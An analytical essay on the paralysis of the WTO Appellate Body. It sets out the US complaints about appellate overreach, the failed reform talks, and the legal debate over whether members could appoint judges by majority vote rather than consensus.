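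The MPIA binds only the governments that join it. WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (March 2026) does not list the United States, India, Indonesia, South Korea or Türkiye among the participants. The EU therefore could not have used the MPIA against Indonesia's nickel ban, and China could not have used it against American tariffs. Brazil takes part, but this will not help it in its current dispute with the United States. The two governments could still agree to arbitration under Article 25 for that dispute alone, as the EU and Türkiye did in a case about medicines that arbitrators decided in 2022. But a government that expects to lose has little reason to give up its veto.

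Peter Van den Bossche, whose seat on the Appellate Body the United States refused to fill in 2017, hopes the MPIA will one day cover all WTO members. In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) expect the Appellate Body to stay out of action for years. They examine whether ideas from the WTO's reform talks could improve the MPIA in the meantime, and conclude that many would weaken it.

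### Postponing adoption by agreement

Governments can also avoid an appeal into the void by obtaining a later deadline for adopting or appealing the panel report, as China and Türkiye did in November in their dispute over electric vehicles (DS629). The 60-day period would normally have ended on 26 September. The two governments had asked for more time before, and the latest extension runs until 17 December.

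Postponing the deadline helps because the ordinary deadline forces the loser to decide early whether to appeal. If it does nothing, the DSB adopts the report automatically, so a government that is still negotiating has good reason to appeal just to protect its position. A postponement removes that pressure and leaves the loser free to appeal or accept the report later. The winner has to wait, but it loses little if the loser could otherwise have blocked the report indefinitely.

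A postponement needs positive consensus, so any member could have refused it. None did, presumably because no other government had anything to gain from refusing. A postponement also depends on both parties wanting to talk, and if the talks fail, the losing government can still file an appeal that cannot be heard.

WTO members are also discussing a more permanent solution. At an information session on 27 October, they considered making panel reports final, according to the WTO. If parties had no right of appeal, they could not suspend a report's adoption under Article 16.4, and the DSB could adopt every report unless its members agreed by consensus to reject it. But governments could no longer have a panel's legal errors corrected, and they would have to amend the DSU, which itself requires a consensus of the members.

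## The United States' case against the Appellate Body

The United States published its full case against the Appellate Body two months after the body lost its quorum. USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) runs to more than 120 pages, with appendices of complaints from both parties in Congress and from earlier trade officials. Its main argument is that judges who read a new duty into the text bind Americans to something their elected representatives have not consented to. Congress approved a set of written obligations in 1994, and under Article 3.2 of the DSU rulings cannot add to or diminish them. USTR sees no democratic legitimacy in a rule imposed by "three individuals sitting in Geneva". American officials still make this argument, and in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) they call the limits in Article 3.2 vital to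 American sovereignty.

### Late rulings and expired terms

The easiest complaint to verify is that appeals took too long. Under Article 17.5 of the DSU, an appeal may "in no case" take longer than 90 days. USTR accepts that the Appellate Body generally met this limit until 2011, but complains that it then routinely overran without consulting the parties, and that some appeals took more than a year. Delay benefits the losing government because WTO remedies apply only to the future. The government must withdraw an illegal duty but need not compensate for the harm the duty did during the case.

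USTR also values the deadline because it limits what judges can write. With only 90 days, judges have to concentrate on the questions that decide the dispute, while a year gives them time for "advisory opinions", USTR's term for views on points that don't affect the outcome. Lawyers then cite those views in later cases, sometimes against governments that took no part in the original dispute.

The second procedural complaint is about Rule 15 of the Appellate Body's working procedures, which lets judges finish appeals they began before their terms ended. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) objects that only the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body can appoint judges, so the Appellate Body cannot extend a term itself. Some former judges kept deciding appeals for more than a year. They continued to receive a monthly stipend and a daily fee while an appeal remained open, which USTR regards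 as a conflict of interest.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Appellate Body's defenders point out that it lacks resources and that some of the provisions governing its work are vague. Neither point answers the complaint about the deadline, because Article 17.5 is not vague and a shortage of staff may excuse late reports but does not make them lawful. Rule 15 is easier to defend. The DSU lets the Appellate Body draw up its own working procedures, which had included the rule since 1996, and a bench that lost a judge in the middle of an appeal might have to start again. Still, it is a stretch to read a power over procedure as allowing the Appellate Body to keep judges on after their appointments by the DSB have expired.

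The United States made both problems worse by refusing to appoint new judges. Each remaining judge had more cases, which slowed appeals, and the Appellate Body depended more on judges whose terms had ended.

USTR also argues that the Appellate Body went beyond questions of law and reviewed panels' findings of fact, including their findings about what a country's own laws mean. In other cases, USTR thinks the Appellate Body did too little. The DSU requires a panel or the Appellate Body to recommend that a government correct any measure it finds illegal. In a dispute over Chinese raw materials, the Appellate Body suggested that no recommendation was necessary if the government had repealed the measure during the case. But the winner needs that recommendation to ask for permission to retaliate, and a government could withdraw a measure just before losing and bring it back afterwards.

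### New obligations

The more serious charge is that the Appellate Body changed the substance of the treaties. WTO rules on subsidies, for example, apply to money from a government or a "public body". USTR reads "public body" to mean any entity that a government controls, which would cover most state-owned companies in China. The Appellate Body required the entity to have or exercise governmental authority, so government control alone was not enough. That made it harder for the United States to impose duties on goods made with cheap inputs from state-owned firms.

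To support the charge, USTR points out that other members had filed 155 complaints against the United States by 2020, over a quarter of the total, while no other member had faced even a hundred. It also cites analyses in which up to about 90% of the complaints pursued against the United States led to a ruling against it, which it calculates as five or six defeats a year. That average is correct only if the 90% applies to all 155 complaints, but many WTO complaints end before a panel reports. A high rate of defeat is also weak evidence of bias, since complainants choose which cases to take to a panel. A comparison with other defendants would be more useful. *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020), a reply written for reporters the day after USTR published its report, attributes the defeats to American conduct and calls the US Commerce Department a "chronic WTO rules violator".

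At the October 2026 meeting of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body, the United States said it had identified 56 examples, from 2000 to 2019, of the Appellate Body departing from the agreements. According to the WTO, it referred to them again in November and argued that the breaches had become systemic while nobody acted on them. The 56 examples are cases where American officials think the Appellate Body went wrong. Whether they are right depends on the wording of the treaty in each case, and the long dispute over "zeroing" shows how hard that can be to settle.

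### Zeroing in anti-dumping cases

A company dumps a product when it charges less for it abroad than at home. If the dumping injures an industry in the importing country, that country may impose an extra duty, up to the margin of dumping. Officials calculate this margin by comparing home and export prices over many sales, and some of the export prices are usually above the home price.

Suppose the home price is $100 and the company exports three units, at $90, $100 and $110. The differences are $10, $0 and minus $10. These add up to zero, so there is no dumping. Under zeroing, officials count the minus $10 as zero, so total dumping is $10 on exports worth $300, a margin of 3.3%. The WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement requires governments to end an investigation if the margin is below 2%, so in this example the company would pay a duty only under zeroing.

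The United States defended zeroing by arguing that a high price on one sale does not undo the harm done by a low price on another. The Anti-Dumping Agreement does not mention zeroing. An unusual provision, Article 17.6(ii), also requires panels to accept a government's reading of the agreement if it is one of several permissible interpretations. USTR argues that the Appellate Body ignored this provision, invented a prohibition, and changed its reasons for it from case to case.

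The Appellate Body reasoned that dumping is a property of the product as a whole, so officials have to count all the sales. Its case is strongest for new investigations, where governments ordinarily compare average prices and the agreement refers to "all comparable export transactions". Its case is weaker for later reviews, where the United States calculates the duty on each importer's shipments separately and the text gives less guidance. A reasonable lawyer could have accepted zeroing in those reviews, as some panels did.

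One of those panels heard a complaint by Mexico about American duties on stainless steel. It sided with the United States, although the Appellate Body had already rejected zeroing in similar reviews. In 2008 the Appellate Body reversed the panel and added that panels should decide the same legal question in the same way unless they have "cogent reasons" to depart from its earlier rulings. USTR points out that this phrase appears in no WTO agreement. It argues that the Appellate Body turned its own readings into binding precedent, which the members had never authorised. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025) repeats the complaint.

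A good reply to the complaint about precedent is that exporters gain little from a ruling if the next panel can ignore it, and the DSU describes the dispute system as a source of "security and predictability". But if panels are to follow earlier rulings, someone has to be able to correct the bad ones. The United States tried to do this in 2007, during the Doha Round of trade talks, by proposing to amend the Anti-Dumping Agreement to permit zeroing. Governments whose exporters benefited from the rulings had no reason to agree, and the round never produced a new text. The United States eventually gave up zeroing in most of its calculations, but part of the dispute continues. In April 2026 it told the DSB that it had revoked its duties on Korean washing machines in 2019, and that it was still consulting about the other measures in that case, which included a later form of zeroing.

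### Why members could not correct a ruling

The defeat over zeroing points to the strongest argument for the American block, which is that a single member can make a ruling law and then stop the others from changing it. The DSB adopts rulings by negative consensus, so the winning government's support is enough. To undo a ruling's legal interpretation, members have to amend the treaty or adopt an authoritative interpretation. The WTO's founding agreement allows a three-quarters majority to adopt an interpretation, but in practice members have insisted on positive consensus, so the winning government can block the correction.

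Lamp explains in *Arrested norm development* that the drafters had intended a different arrangement. Governments lost the power to block reports when they sat as the DSB, but kept the "exclusive authority" to interpret the treaties when they sat as the WTO's General Council or Ministerial Conference. In 30 years they have not adopted one authoritative interpretation, and Lamp argues that panels and the Appellate Body filled the gap. He attributes the crisis as much to members' "underreach" as to the judges' overreach.

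Robert Lighthizer, the US Trade Representative in Trump's first term, argued that other governments preferred to litigate for concessions that they could never have won in negotiations. His successor under Biden, Katherine Tai, took the same view. Jennifer Hillman, a former Appellate Body member, told the Senate Finance Committee in 2020 that the strength of the dispute system had contributed to a lack of balance in the WTO. Lamp accepts part of Lighthizer's argument but finds it incomplete because it does not explain why members never used the procedures for reversing the results of such litigation.

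He adds that WTO members expect any member that asks for a change to offer a concession in return, even when the change would only restore what everyone originally agreed. A government that thinks a ruling took away a right it had bargained for would have to bargain for it again. From the American point of view, this is plainly unfair. Other governments may think the ruling took away no right and correctly interpreted a text that the United States signed.

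American policy was also part of the difficulty. Besides adopting formal interpretations, members can guide judges through less formal agreements on what a provision means, which judges must take into account under the general law of treaties. The Appellate Body gave weight to some decisions of this kind. USTR's 2020 report lists this as another breach because, in USTR's view, only the formal procedure counts. USTR's *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute Settlement Body* (2018) also treats authoritative interpretation as a separate process that belongs to the members. This is a respectable reading of the founding agreement, but it left members with only the formal procedure, which they had never managed to use. In December 2024, the United States itself proposed using that procedure to interpret the exceptions that let governments restrict trade for security reasons.

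Appointments to the Appellate Body needed American agreement, so the United States could refuse them to prevent more rulings like those on zeroing and public bodies. It had other options, such as keeping its measures and accepting retaliation, but those dealt with one case at a time. Refusing appointments was the only step that looked lawful, put pressure on the whole Appellate Body and needed no other country's help.

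### Whether the complaints justify the block

Even if all the complaints were right, the United States would not necessarily have been entitled to block appointments to the Appellate Body. Jens Lehne's 2019 book *Crisis at the WTO* examines whether the blocking is legally justified.

The case against the United States starts from Article 17.2's duty to fill vacancies, which Colombia invoked in November. On this view, the duty limits how members can use their votes in the DSB, so a government may object to a particular candidate, because consensus would otherwise mean nothing, but may not block all appointments.

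The United States can answer that the duty to fill vacancies falls on the DSB, which acts only by consensus, and that Article 2.4 does not require a member to give reasons for objecting. If a member had to join a consensus it disagreed with, decisions would no longer be made by consensus. This is a serious argument, but it would leave the word "shall" in Article 17.2 with no effect whenever one government wanted to keep seats vacant.

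Another possible defence is that the Appellate Body broke the rules first. International law sometimes lets a country suspend its own obligations in response to a breach, but the response has to be aimed at the country responsible. The Appellate Body is not a country, and the members who lost their right of appeal did not write its reports. In its report, USTR accuses "certain WTO Members" of allowing or encouraging the judges to overreach, which could begin to answer this objection but would at most justify action against those members. The DSU also requires governments that want redress for a breach of WTO rules to use its procedures rather than judge the matter themselves.

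On balance, the other members have the stronger legal argument, but they have no good way to get a binding ruling on it. Any of them could bring a complaint that the block on appointments violates Article 17.2. If a panel agreed, the United States could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

### The block as pressure for reform

The block might still be defensible as a way to force a change that members would not otherwise discuss. *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* describes it as pressure on the WTO to reform the court. The best evidence for this view is that other members offered concessions on nearly every point in 2019, once the court was about to close. By USTR's account, the United States had by then complained for more than 20 years with little result.

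David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador and the chair of the Dispute Settlement Body, collected these concessions in a draft decision in October 2019. Members considered the draft in the General Council that December, days before the Appellate Body lost its quorum.

| American complaint | What Walker's draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Reports later than 90 days | Confirm the limit, but let the parties agree to more time in complex cases or busy periods |
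| Judges serving after their terms (Rule 15) | Give judges no new cases in their last 60 days, and let them finish an appeal only if its hearing took place before the term ended |
| Review of domestic law | Treat domestic law as a question of fact, which the court cannot review |
| Advisory opinions | Bar rulings on issues that neither party has raised |
| Binding precedent | Declare that rulings create no precedent, while telling panels to take relevant ones into account |
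| New obligations | Repeat the ban on adding to obligations, and require judges to follow Article 17.6(ii) in anti-dumping cases |

The draft would also have started the selection of a new judge automatically 180 days before a term ended, but the DSB would still have needed consensus to appoint anyone.

The United States rejected the draft decision on reforming the Appellate Body. Dennis Shea, the American ambassador, argued that members first had to understand why the Appellate Body had felt free to ignore rules that were already clear. His objection had merit, because much of the draft repeated existing law, and judges who had disregarded the rule that appeals should "in no case" exceed 90 days could do so again. But the United States did not propose a stronger remedy, such as a penalty for late reports or an outside review of the judges' work. Two months later, the Office of the US Trade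 Representative wrote that its report on the Appellate Body was meant to explain the problem and "not dictate solutions". Other governments therefore did not know what they would have to concede to restore the Appellate Body.

The next attempt began in June 2022, when members at a conference of trade ministers in Geneva undertook to have a fully working dispute system by 2024. Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat, started coordinating informal talks in February 2023. That July the United States circulated a paper on the subject, but it contained no proposals, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026).

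Molina's talks produced a text of more than 50 pages, which the WTO published on 16 February 2024. It addressed how to correct rulings. Lamp explains that WTO committees would have discussed the practical effects of adopted reports, and that a new Advisory Working Group would have examined disputed interpretations. The group could have suggested an authoritative interpretation, recommended that the DSB agree not to treat a reading as persuasive, or recorded that members disagreed. This would have given the United States a regular place to contest rulings, but the first two outcomes would have depended on the agreement of other members, including the winner of the dispute. The text did not settle what should happen to appeals, the hardest question.

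Guatemala reportedly dismissed Molina five days after the text appeared, and his talks ended. Ministers met in Abu Dhabi later that month without agreeing on anything specific. Usha Dwarka-Canabady, the ambassador of Mauritius, took over in May 2024 and made some progress, but members missed the year-end deadline. Trade β Blog finds no reports of progress since December 2024.

It is hard to tell how much the United States is to blame for this failure, because other members also disagreed about what a reformed system should look like. But the American position has hardened. In April 2026 the United States told the DSB that members would need to reflect on "whether it is possible to achieve a reformed system" before any talks would be productive. It also criticised the proposal to fill the seats as an attempt to restore the conditions that had caused the problems. Other members have much less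 to offer a government that doubts any standing court is worth having than one that wants a better court.

The United States also benefits from the Appellate Body's vacancies. Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026) reports that in February the United States appealed a panel ruling against tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, its 2022 clean energy law, at the same meeting where it refused for the 95th time to fill the vacancies. With no members to hear the appeal, the ruling is blocked. Any agreement to revive the Appellate Body would have to be worth more to the United States than the ability to block rulings this way. The United States did not have this advantage to give up in 2017, when the Appellate Body could still hear appeals.

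Members put off further talks on dispute settlement until after the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. Ministers there discussed WTO reform in general for a day, with no meaningful outcome. In May the new chair of the DSB, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil, announced that he intended to restart the talks, as Kanth (2026) reported in *WTO*. The EU (2026), which wants the Appellate Body restored, told the DSB in July that conditions had not changed since before Yaoundé. It saw no particular need even for the information sessions the chair had proposed, but would accept them if they remained "purely informational". The wider reform talks do not cover dispute settlement. The WTO (2026) lists their four subjects as decision-making, foundational issues, development and a level playing field.

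The information sessions went ahead in the autumn. On 27 October, after the chair summarised an informal meeting for the DSB, the United States warned against any future report that tried to summarise members' views. The remark is public because the United States posted its statement online. Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026) notes that the WTO Secretariat published no news item on that day's DSB meeting. In the same week the Director-General, Okonjo-Iweala, told reporters that reform was moving "much more slowly than we'd like", according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). The third session, on 24 November, dealt with poorer countries' access to dispute settlement, the only subject on which members' positions had begun to converge before the talks stalled in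 2024.

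## The case that members could and should have voted

Some trade lawyers think the other members never needed American agreement to fill the seats. On their account, the consensus rule for appointing judges was a design error, and the WTO's founding treaty already allows members to resolve it by voting. *The Uniqueness of WTO Court Elections as Compared to other Multilateral Courts* (2020) compares the Appellate Body with the International Court of Justice, the International Criminal Court and the Law of the Sea tribunal, and finds that only the Appellate Body needs a consensus to elect a judge. *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body* (Pan, 2025) reports that the law professor Geraldo Vidigal went through the negotiating history and found that governments may not have noticed the danger of requiring consensus.

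The power to vote comes from Article IX:1 of the WTO Agreement, the founding treaty to which the DSU is an annex. The text, reproduced in the WTO's *Article IX Decision-Making*, requires members to keep deciding by consensus, as they did under GATT. But where they cannot reach a consensus, "the matter at issue shall be decided by voting". They vote in the Ministerial Conference, which meets about every two years, or in the General Council, which acts for it between meetings. A majority of the votes cast is enough unless the WTO agreements provide otherwise.

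Members have hardly ever used their power to vote. Hillman wrote in *Three Approaches to Fixing the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body* (2018) that they had never voted on anything. But Pan found that the General Council put Ecuador's accession and some draft waivers to a postal ballot in 1995.

### The footnote on the DSB

A footnote to Article IX:1 makes an exception for the DSB. When the General Council convenes as the DSB, it can take decisions "only in accordance with" Article 2.4 of the DSU. That article requires consensus and does not provide for a vote if consensus fails, so the chair cannot call one when the United States objects to an appointment.

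The footnote is a bigger obstacle than Article 2.4 because it is part of the WTO Agreement, which prevails over the DSU if the two conflict (Article XVI:3). If only the DSU required consensus, members could argue that the WTO Agreement's voting rule overrides that requirement. But the footnote limits that voting rule itself, so it is hard to find a conflict.

Members also cannot easily change the consensus requirement. An amendment to Article IX takes effect only if every member accepts it, and an amendment to the DSU needs a consensus, so the United States could block either. Changing the rules of procedure would not be enough. South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) explains that those rules rank below the WTO Agreement. They can allow a deadlocked matter to be sent to another body, but they cannot change what counts as consensus.

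The law firm Steptoe writes in *Tensions Between Consensus and Voting in WTO Decision Making* that the prevailing view, shared by the United States and other members, is that the DSB must decide by consensus. Anyone who wants a vote has to explain why the footnote does not apply.

### A vote as an emergency measure

Pieter Jan Kuijper, a law professor in Amsterdam and former head of the WTO's legal affairs division, proposed a vote in November 2017, when the Appellate Body still had five judges. *What to do about the US Attack on the Appellate Body?* (Kuijper, 2017) argued that the WTO was about to lose one of its two main functions and that emergencies justify steps an organisation would not normally take. His precedent was the Uniting for Peace resolution of 1950, in which the UN General Assembly claimed a power to act when a veto paralysed the Security Council. He wanted the General Council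 to appoint the judges by majority vote just this once, while staying open to talks with the United States.

The emergency is a reason for members to use an unusual power, but it does not show that they have one. Uniting for Peace is a limited precedent, because it let the General Assembly recommend action but not make binding decisions in the Security Council's place. Besides citing the emergency, Kuijper argued that Article IX:1 provides a decision method that the DSU lacks, that this difference is a conflict, and that Article XVI:3 resolves it in favour of voting. The footnote makes this argument difficult to sustain.

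He also hoped that members might not have to vote. When Georgia was holding up Russia's entry to the WTO, he recalled, a clear hint that other members might outvote it made the Georgian government reconsider. The threat of a vote can work even if the vote's legality is uncertain, as long as the government under pressure believes the others would hold it.

### Appointments and decisions

A year later, Hillman based her argument on the wording of Article 2.4, which requires consensus when the DSB has to "take a decision". She argued that a vote to fill the seats would be an appointment, not a decision, and would carry out the duty in Article 17.2 to fill vacancies. Under her plan, members would first amend the DSU to meet the American complaints about procedure, then run the usual selection process. They would vote in the General Council only if the United States still blocked the candidates.

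The distinction between an appointment and a decision is weak. WTO members treated the reappointment of a judge in 2013 as a formal decision, and Pan reports Vidigal's reply that the DSU gives the DSB no way to act except by decision. The majority rule in Article IX:1 also covers "decisions", so if an appointment is not a decision, no rule lets a majority of the General Council make it.

Hillman also relied on Article XVI:3. She saw a conflict between the American use of the consensus rule to shut down the Appellate Body and the WTO's duty under its founding treaty to administer the DSU. But Article XVI:3 covers conflicts between provisions, and a member's misuse of one provision does not make it conflict with another.

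Ernst-Ulrich Petersmann, another legal scholar, argued that the block was illegal because the United States was breaching its duty of good faith and the duty to keep the Appellate Body at seven members. He also thought it was in effect amending the DSU without following the amendment procedure. He concluded that the other members were legally required, not just allowed, to restore the Appellate Body by majority vote in the General Council or the Ministerial Conference. He thought this need not lead to votes on trade policy, because members would only be carrying out an obligation they all shared.

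A breach by the United States would not by itself entitle the other members to appoint judges by a different procedure. Vidigal relied on an ICJ opinion of July 1950 for this point. The peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania after the Second World War provided for commissions to settle disputes. Each side was to name one member, and the UN Secretary-General could appoint a third if the two sides did not agree on one. The three governments refused to name their members. The ICJ advised that the Secretary-General could not then appoint the third member, even though the refusal left the commissions unable to work. By the same reasoning, a breach of Article 17.2 would not give the General Council a power of appointment that the WTO treaties had not already given it.

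### Whether the General Council can act as itself

Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thinks the General Council already has the power to make the appointments. Gao's *Beyond the MPIA* starts with Article IV:1, which lets the Ministerial Conference decide all matters under the WTO's trade agreements. The General Council exercises the same authority between conferences. Article IV:3 provides that the General Council "shall convene as appropriate" to carry out the DSB's responsibilities, and Gao infers that it becomes the DSB only when it convenes as the DSB. Members could therefore put the appointments on the General Council's own agenda and vote there, and the footnote would not apply. Hillman called a vote the "ugly" solution, but Gao's *The Resurrection of the Appellate Body* (2019) calls it "good".

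In *The Demise of the WTO Appellate Body* (2021), the former judge Peter Van den Bossche draws the opposite conclusion from Article IV:3. He points out that Article 17.2 explicitly gives the DSB the power to make appointments. He argues that whenever the General Council discusses a dispute settlement matter, it does so as the DSB and can decide only by consensus. On this reading, putting appointments on the General Council's agenda would not allow members to vote on them.

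Gao answers that critics are rewriting Article 2.4, which requires consensus for decisions of the DSB, by treating it as if it covered decisions by any WTO body about disputes. Past practice gives him some support. The General Council held a special session in November 2000 on how the Appellate Body handled submissions from outsiders, and China raised the selection of judges in the General Council in May 2018. David Walker's 2019 draft was also a proposed General Council decision. If Van den Bossche's reading were strictly right, members should have held all these discussions in the DSB. But the General Council did not vote in any of these three cases, or exercise a power that the DSU expressly gives to the DSB.

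Van den Bossche himself suggests that members could refer the appointments to the Ministerial Conference, which he believes can take all its decisions by majority vote. He thinks members are highly unlikely to do this. Pan adds that if the Ministerial Conference can vote, it would be too formalistic to stop the General Council from voting on its behalf.

In *Appointing Appellate Body Members by Majority would Undermine, Not Preserve the Rule of Law*, Vidigal (2020) calls appointment by majority "unwarranted under WTO rules". The argument rests on Article IV:1, which requires the Ministerial Conference to follow the "specific requirements for decision-making" in the WTO Agreement and in the relevant trade agreement. For appointments, the relevant agreement is the DSU, which requires consensus. Gao replies that Article IV:1 also refers to the requirements of the WTO Agreement, which allows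 voting and prevails in a conflict. But the majority rule in Article IX:1 applies only where the relevant trade agreement does not provide otherwise, so the two treaties can be read together without a conflict.

The disagreement is about whether Article 2.4 applies only to the DSB or to any decision on the matters the DSB handles. The wording favours Gao, since it mentions only decisions of the DSB. But if members could avoid the DSB's rules by meeting as the General Council, a majority might also try to reject a panel report there, even though negative consensus would oblige the DSB to adopt it. Gao's argument is respectable, but it would weaken both the American veto over judges and the protection that the DSU gives to governments that win disputes.

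### An interpretation by three quarters of the members

Members could try to settle the question themselves under Article IX:2, which lets the Ministerial Conference or the General Council adopt an authoritative interpretation of the WTO agreements by a three-quarters majority. Hillman suggested an interpretation confirming that members have a collective duty to fill the vacancies. Petersmann wanted it to also confirm their power to act by majority. Even Vidigal saw promise in this route and drafted a text in *Appointing Appellate Body Members by Majority* (2021).

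One advantage of an interpretation is that the treaty itself sets the majority needed to adopt it. But Article IX:2 also forbids members to use interpretations in a way that would undermine the rules on amendment. Hillman's version would probably pass this test, since it stays close to the wording of Article 17.2. It would not appoint anyone, though, and the United States could keep objecting in the DSB. Petersmann's version would make a vote possible, but the United States could call it a disguised amendment of Article 2.4, and such an amendment needs consensus.

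Vidigal would prefer members to adopt the interpretation by consensus, because it would then count as an agreement among all the parties about what the treaty means. Pan considers this too optimistic. The United States would have to join a consensus whose purpose was to end its own veto.

### Why Pan would appoint only six judges

In a February 2025 article in the *World Trade Review*, published soon after Trump returned to office, Pan presents a General Council vote as a backup if reform talks fail. Pan concedes that earlier arguments had not settled the legal question, and turns to how international courts interpret organisations' founding treaties. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the ICJ said that interpreting such treaties may call for attention to the organisation's objectives, its practice and "the imperatives associated with the effective performance of its functions".

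Pan relies on the last of these, and on three cases in which the ICJ recognised powers that the UN Charter does not spell out. In 1949 the court held that the UN could claim compensation for injuries to its staff, although there were other ways to obtain it. In 1950 it held that the General Assembly could supervise South Africa's rule over South-West Africa, now Namibia, after the League of Nations had dissolved. In 1954 it held that the Assembly could set up a UN staff tribunal whose awards bound the Assembly itself. Pan infers that a measure can be essential even when alternatives exist, and that a vote to revive the Appellate Body would qualify. He distinguishes Vidigal's peace treaties case because it concerned an ordinary dispute clause, not the constitution of an organisation.

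These cases support Pan's argument less than he suggests. In each, the ICJ was filling a gap in the Charter, whereas the DSU specifies which body appoints the judges and how that body decides. Pan accepts that his approach cannot justify something the treaty prohibits, so he still needs Gao's reading of the footnote, or something close to it, to be at least plausible. He also argues that if more than three quarters of the members supported the vote, lawyers should presume that it was valid. That presumption would most likely be challenged before the revived Appellate Body, whose judges would be ruling on their own appointments.

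He chose fewer than seven judges to address the political worries that one vote would lead to others and that a restored court would remove the pressure for reform. A statement that the vote set no precedent would not be enough, since members could repeat the same statement at the next vote. Leaving a seat empty would show that members were making a repair and that full restoration still depended on negotiation.

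Three to six judges would be enough, since three can hear an appeal. Pan prefers six because a smaller court would be slower, concentrate power, and make it harder to share the seats among the members. The United States has customarily had one of the seven seats and would be unlikely to nominate anyone, so the other six could go to the rest of the membership much as before. He also considers a court of fewer than seven judges legally safer than one of more than seven, because Article 17 clearly rules out more than seven but sets no deadline for filling a vacancy. That argument is awkward for his side, because the United States could use it to defend its own delay.

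Pan would also consider Petersmann's suggestion that members promise not to use the revived Appellate Body against the United States until they have dealt with its concerns. Such a promise might make the vote easier to accept, but it would not help Brazil in its dispute over American tariffs.

A single majority vote might not restore the Appellate Body for long, because its judges serve four-year terms. If the United States still refused to cooperate when those terms ended, members would have to vote again to reappoint or replace the judges. Vidigal's *Loophole or Fire Alarm?* (2021) argues that even seven new judges would not be enough to secure the WTO's future operation.

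Waiting also weakens the legal case for a vote. Courts take an organisation's practice into account when they interpret its founding treaty, so each year without a vote makes it easier to argue that members have accepted the power to block appointments as part of the system. The same footnote would have been an obstacle in 2018 or 2019, but the record of acquiescence would have been much shorter.

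### Counting the votes

The WTO has 166 members, so a two-thirds majority would take 111 votes and a three-quarters majority would take 125. The joint proposal to fill the Appellate Body's seats had 132 sponsors in November 2026, more than either majority would require.

| What members would decide | Majority required | Votes needed | Do 132 sponsors suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint judges in the General Council (if lawful) | More than half of the votes cast | 83 of 165 if everyone votes | Yes |
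| Amend most provisions of the WTO Agreement | Two thirds of members | 111 | Yes |
| Adopt an authoritative interpretation | Three quarters of members | 125 | Yes |
| Amend Article IX, including its footnote | All members | 166 | No |
| Amend the DSU | Consensus | No objection from any member present | No |

The European Union and its member states hold 28 of the 166 memberships but have only 27 votes when the EU votes for them, so there are 165 votes in all. If the 132 sponsors include all 28, as the early totals did, they have 131 votes. That is six more than an interpretation needs, so seven defections would defeat it. Without the EU's 27 votes, the sponsors would have 104, which is enough for a simple majority but not for two thirds.

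A simple majority would be much easier to reach. If all 34 members outside the group voted against the appointments, 35 votes in favour would carry them, provided everyone else abstained. But Pan warns that a court with only narrow support might not last, because opponents could refuse to take part in its cases or try to block its budget. The WTO Agreement allows members to adopt the budget by a two-thirds majority, though they have always done so by consensus.

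None of these figures shows how many governments would vote. The sponsors have asked the DSB to start selecting judges by consensus, which they can do without confronting the United States or departing from a practice many of them value. Some sponsors could also lose from a working court. Indonesia, for example, has protected its nickel export ban since 2022 with an appeal that new judges could hear. Pan acknowledges that support for the joint proposal would not easily turn into support for a vote, and thinks the lack of serious discussion among members suggests they doubt a vote would be legal.

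Members might also have to vote twice. Hillman points out that the General Council begins each meeting by approving its agenda by consensus. When India objected in 2017 to an item on making foreign investment easier, members reconvened eight days later with a new title that made clear they were not starting formal negotiations. If the United States objected to an item on appointing judges, the sponsors would have to outvote it on the agenda before they could vote on the judges.

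## The case for keeping consensus

For years, the sponsors of the joint proposal have had enough votes on paper to appoint judges, but they have never called a vote. Robert Wolfe, a Canadian policy scholar, and Peter Ungphakorn, a journalist who used to work in the WTO Secretariat, think a vote would be a mistake. In their 2025 article in *Trade, Law and Development*, they partly blame consensus for the WTO's deadlock, but they expect voting to do more damage than the deadlock, because governments accept binding trade rules on the understanding that nobody can outvote them.

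### Why an outvoted government might not comply

WTO agreements limit what governments can do at home. They cap import duties and farm subsidies, for example, and require at least 20 years of protection for patents. Each government has to persuade its parliament to accept these limits, and the parliament often has to pass new laws to carry them out. Wolfe and Ungphakorn argue that a parliament is less likely to pass such a law if its government opposed the rule in Geneva and was outvoted. They imagine a majority telling the United States to scrap its Farm Bill, or Japan to open its rice market fully. They expect the outvoted government would refuse, and that the system of rules would break down if this kept happening.

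*Living Without the Appellate Body* (Vidigal, 2019) similarly argues that if small traders regularly outvoted large ones, WTO law would become a set of unrealistic declarations that no longer governed most trade. Six members, including the United States, China and the EU, accounted for over 55% of world trade in goods, while most members each accounted for less than 1%. Vidigal adds that each member let judges enforce its existing commitments on the condition that it kept control, through consensus, over new ones.

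These arguments are stronger for new trade rules than for appointments. The United States agreed in 1994 to a seven-member Appellate Body, so filling the seats would create no new obligation for it and require no legislation from Congress. The WTO Agreement already protects outvoted members, since an amendment that changes members' rights and obligations normally binds only those that accept it.

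The United States would probably refuse to comply later, when the new judges ruled against it, and would deny that they were lawfully appointed. The winning government would still be better off than it is now, because the DSB could adopt the ruling and authorise retaliation. But if the United States rejected the court altogether, it might respond with more tariffs.

Consent also does less to ensure compliance than this defence of consensus suggests. Wolfe and Ungphakorn may be right that a large member would ignore a rule it had voted against, but the United States is already ignoring rules it agreed to. They themselves accuse Trump of tearing up agreements that the United States negotiated and signed, and think his tariffs probably break several WTO rules.

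### The votes that members avoided

No vote has tested the prediction that an outvoted member would refuse to comply. Members voted by post on Ecuador's accession in 1995, but nobody was outvoted. According to Wolfe and Ungphakorn, members soon decided that they had misread the rules and had not needed a ballot, because they already had a consensus to admit Ecuador. The WTO has admitted every later member by consensus.

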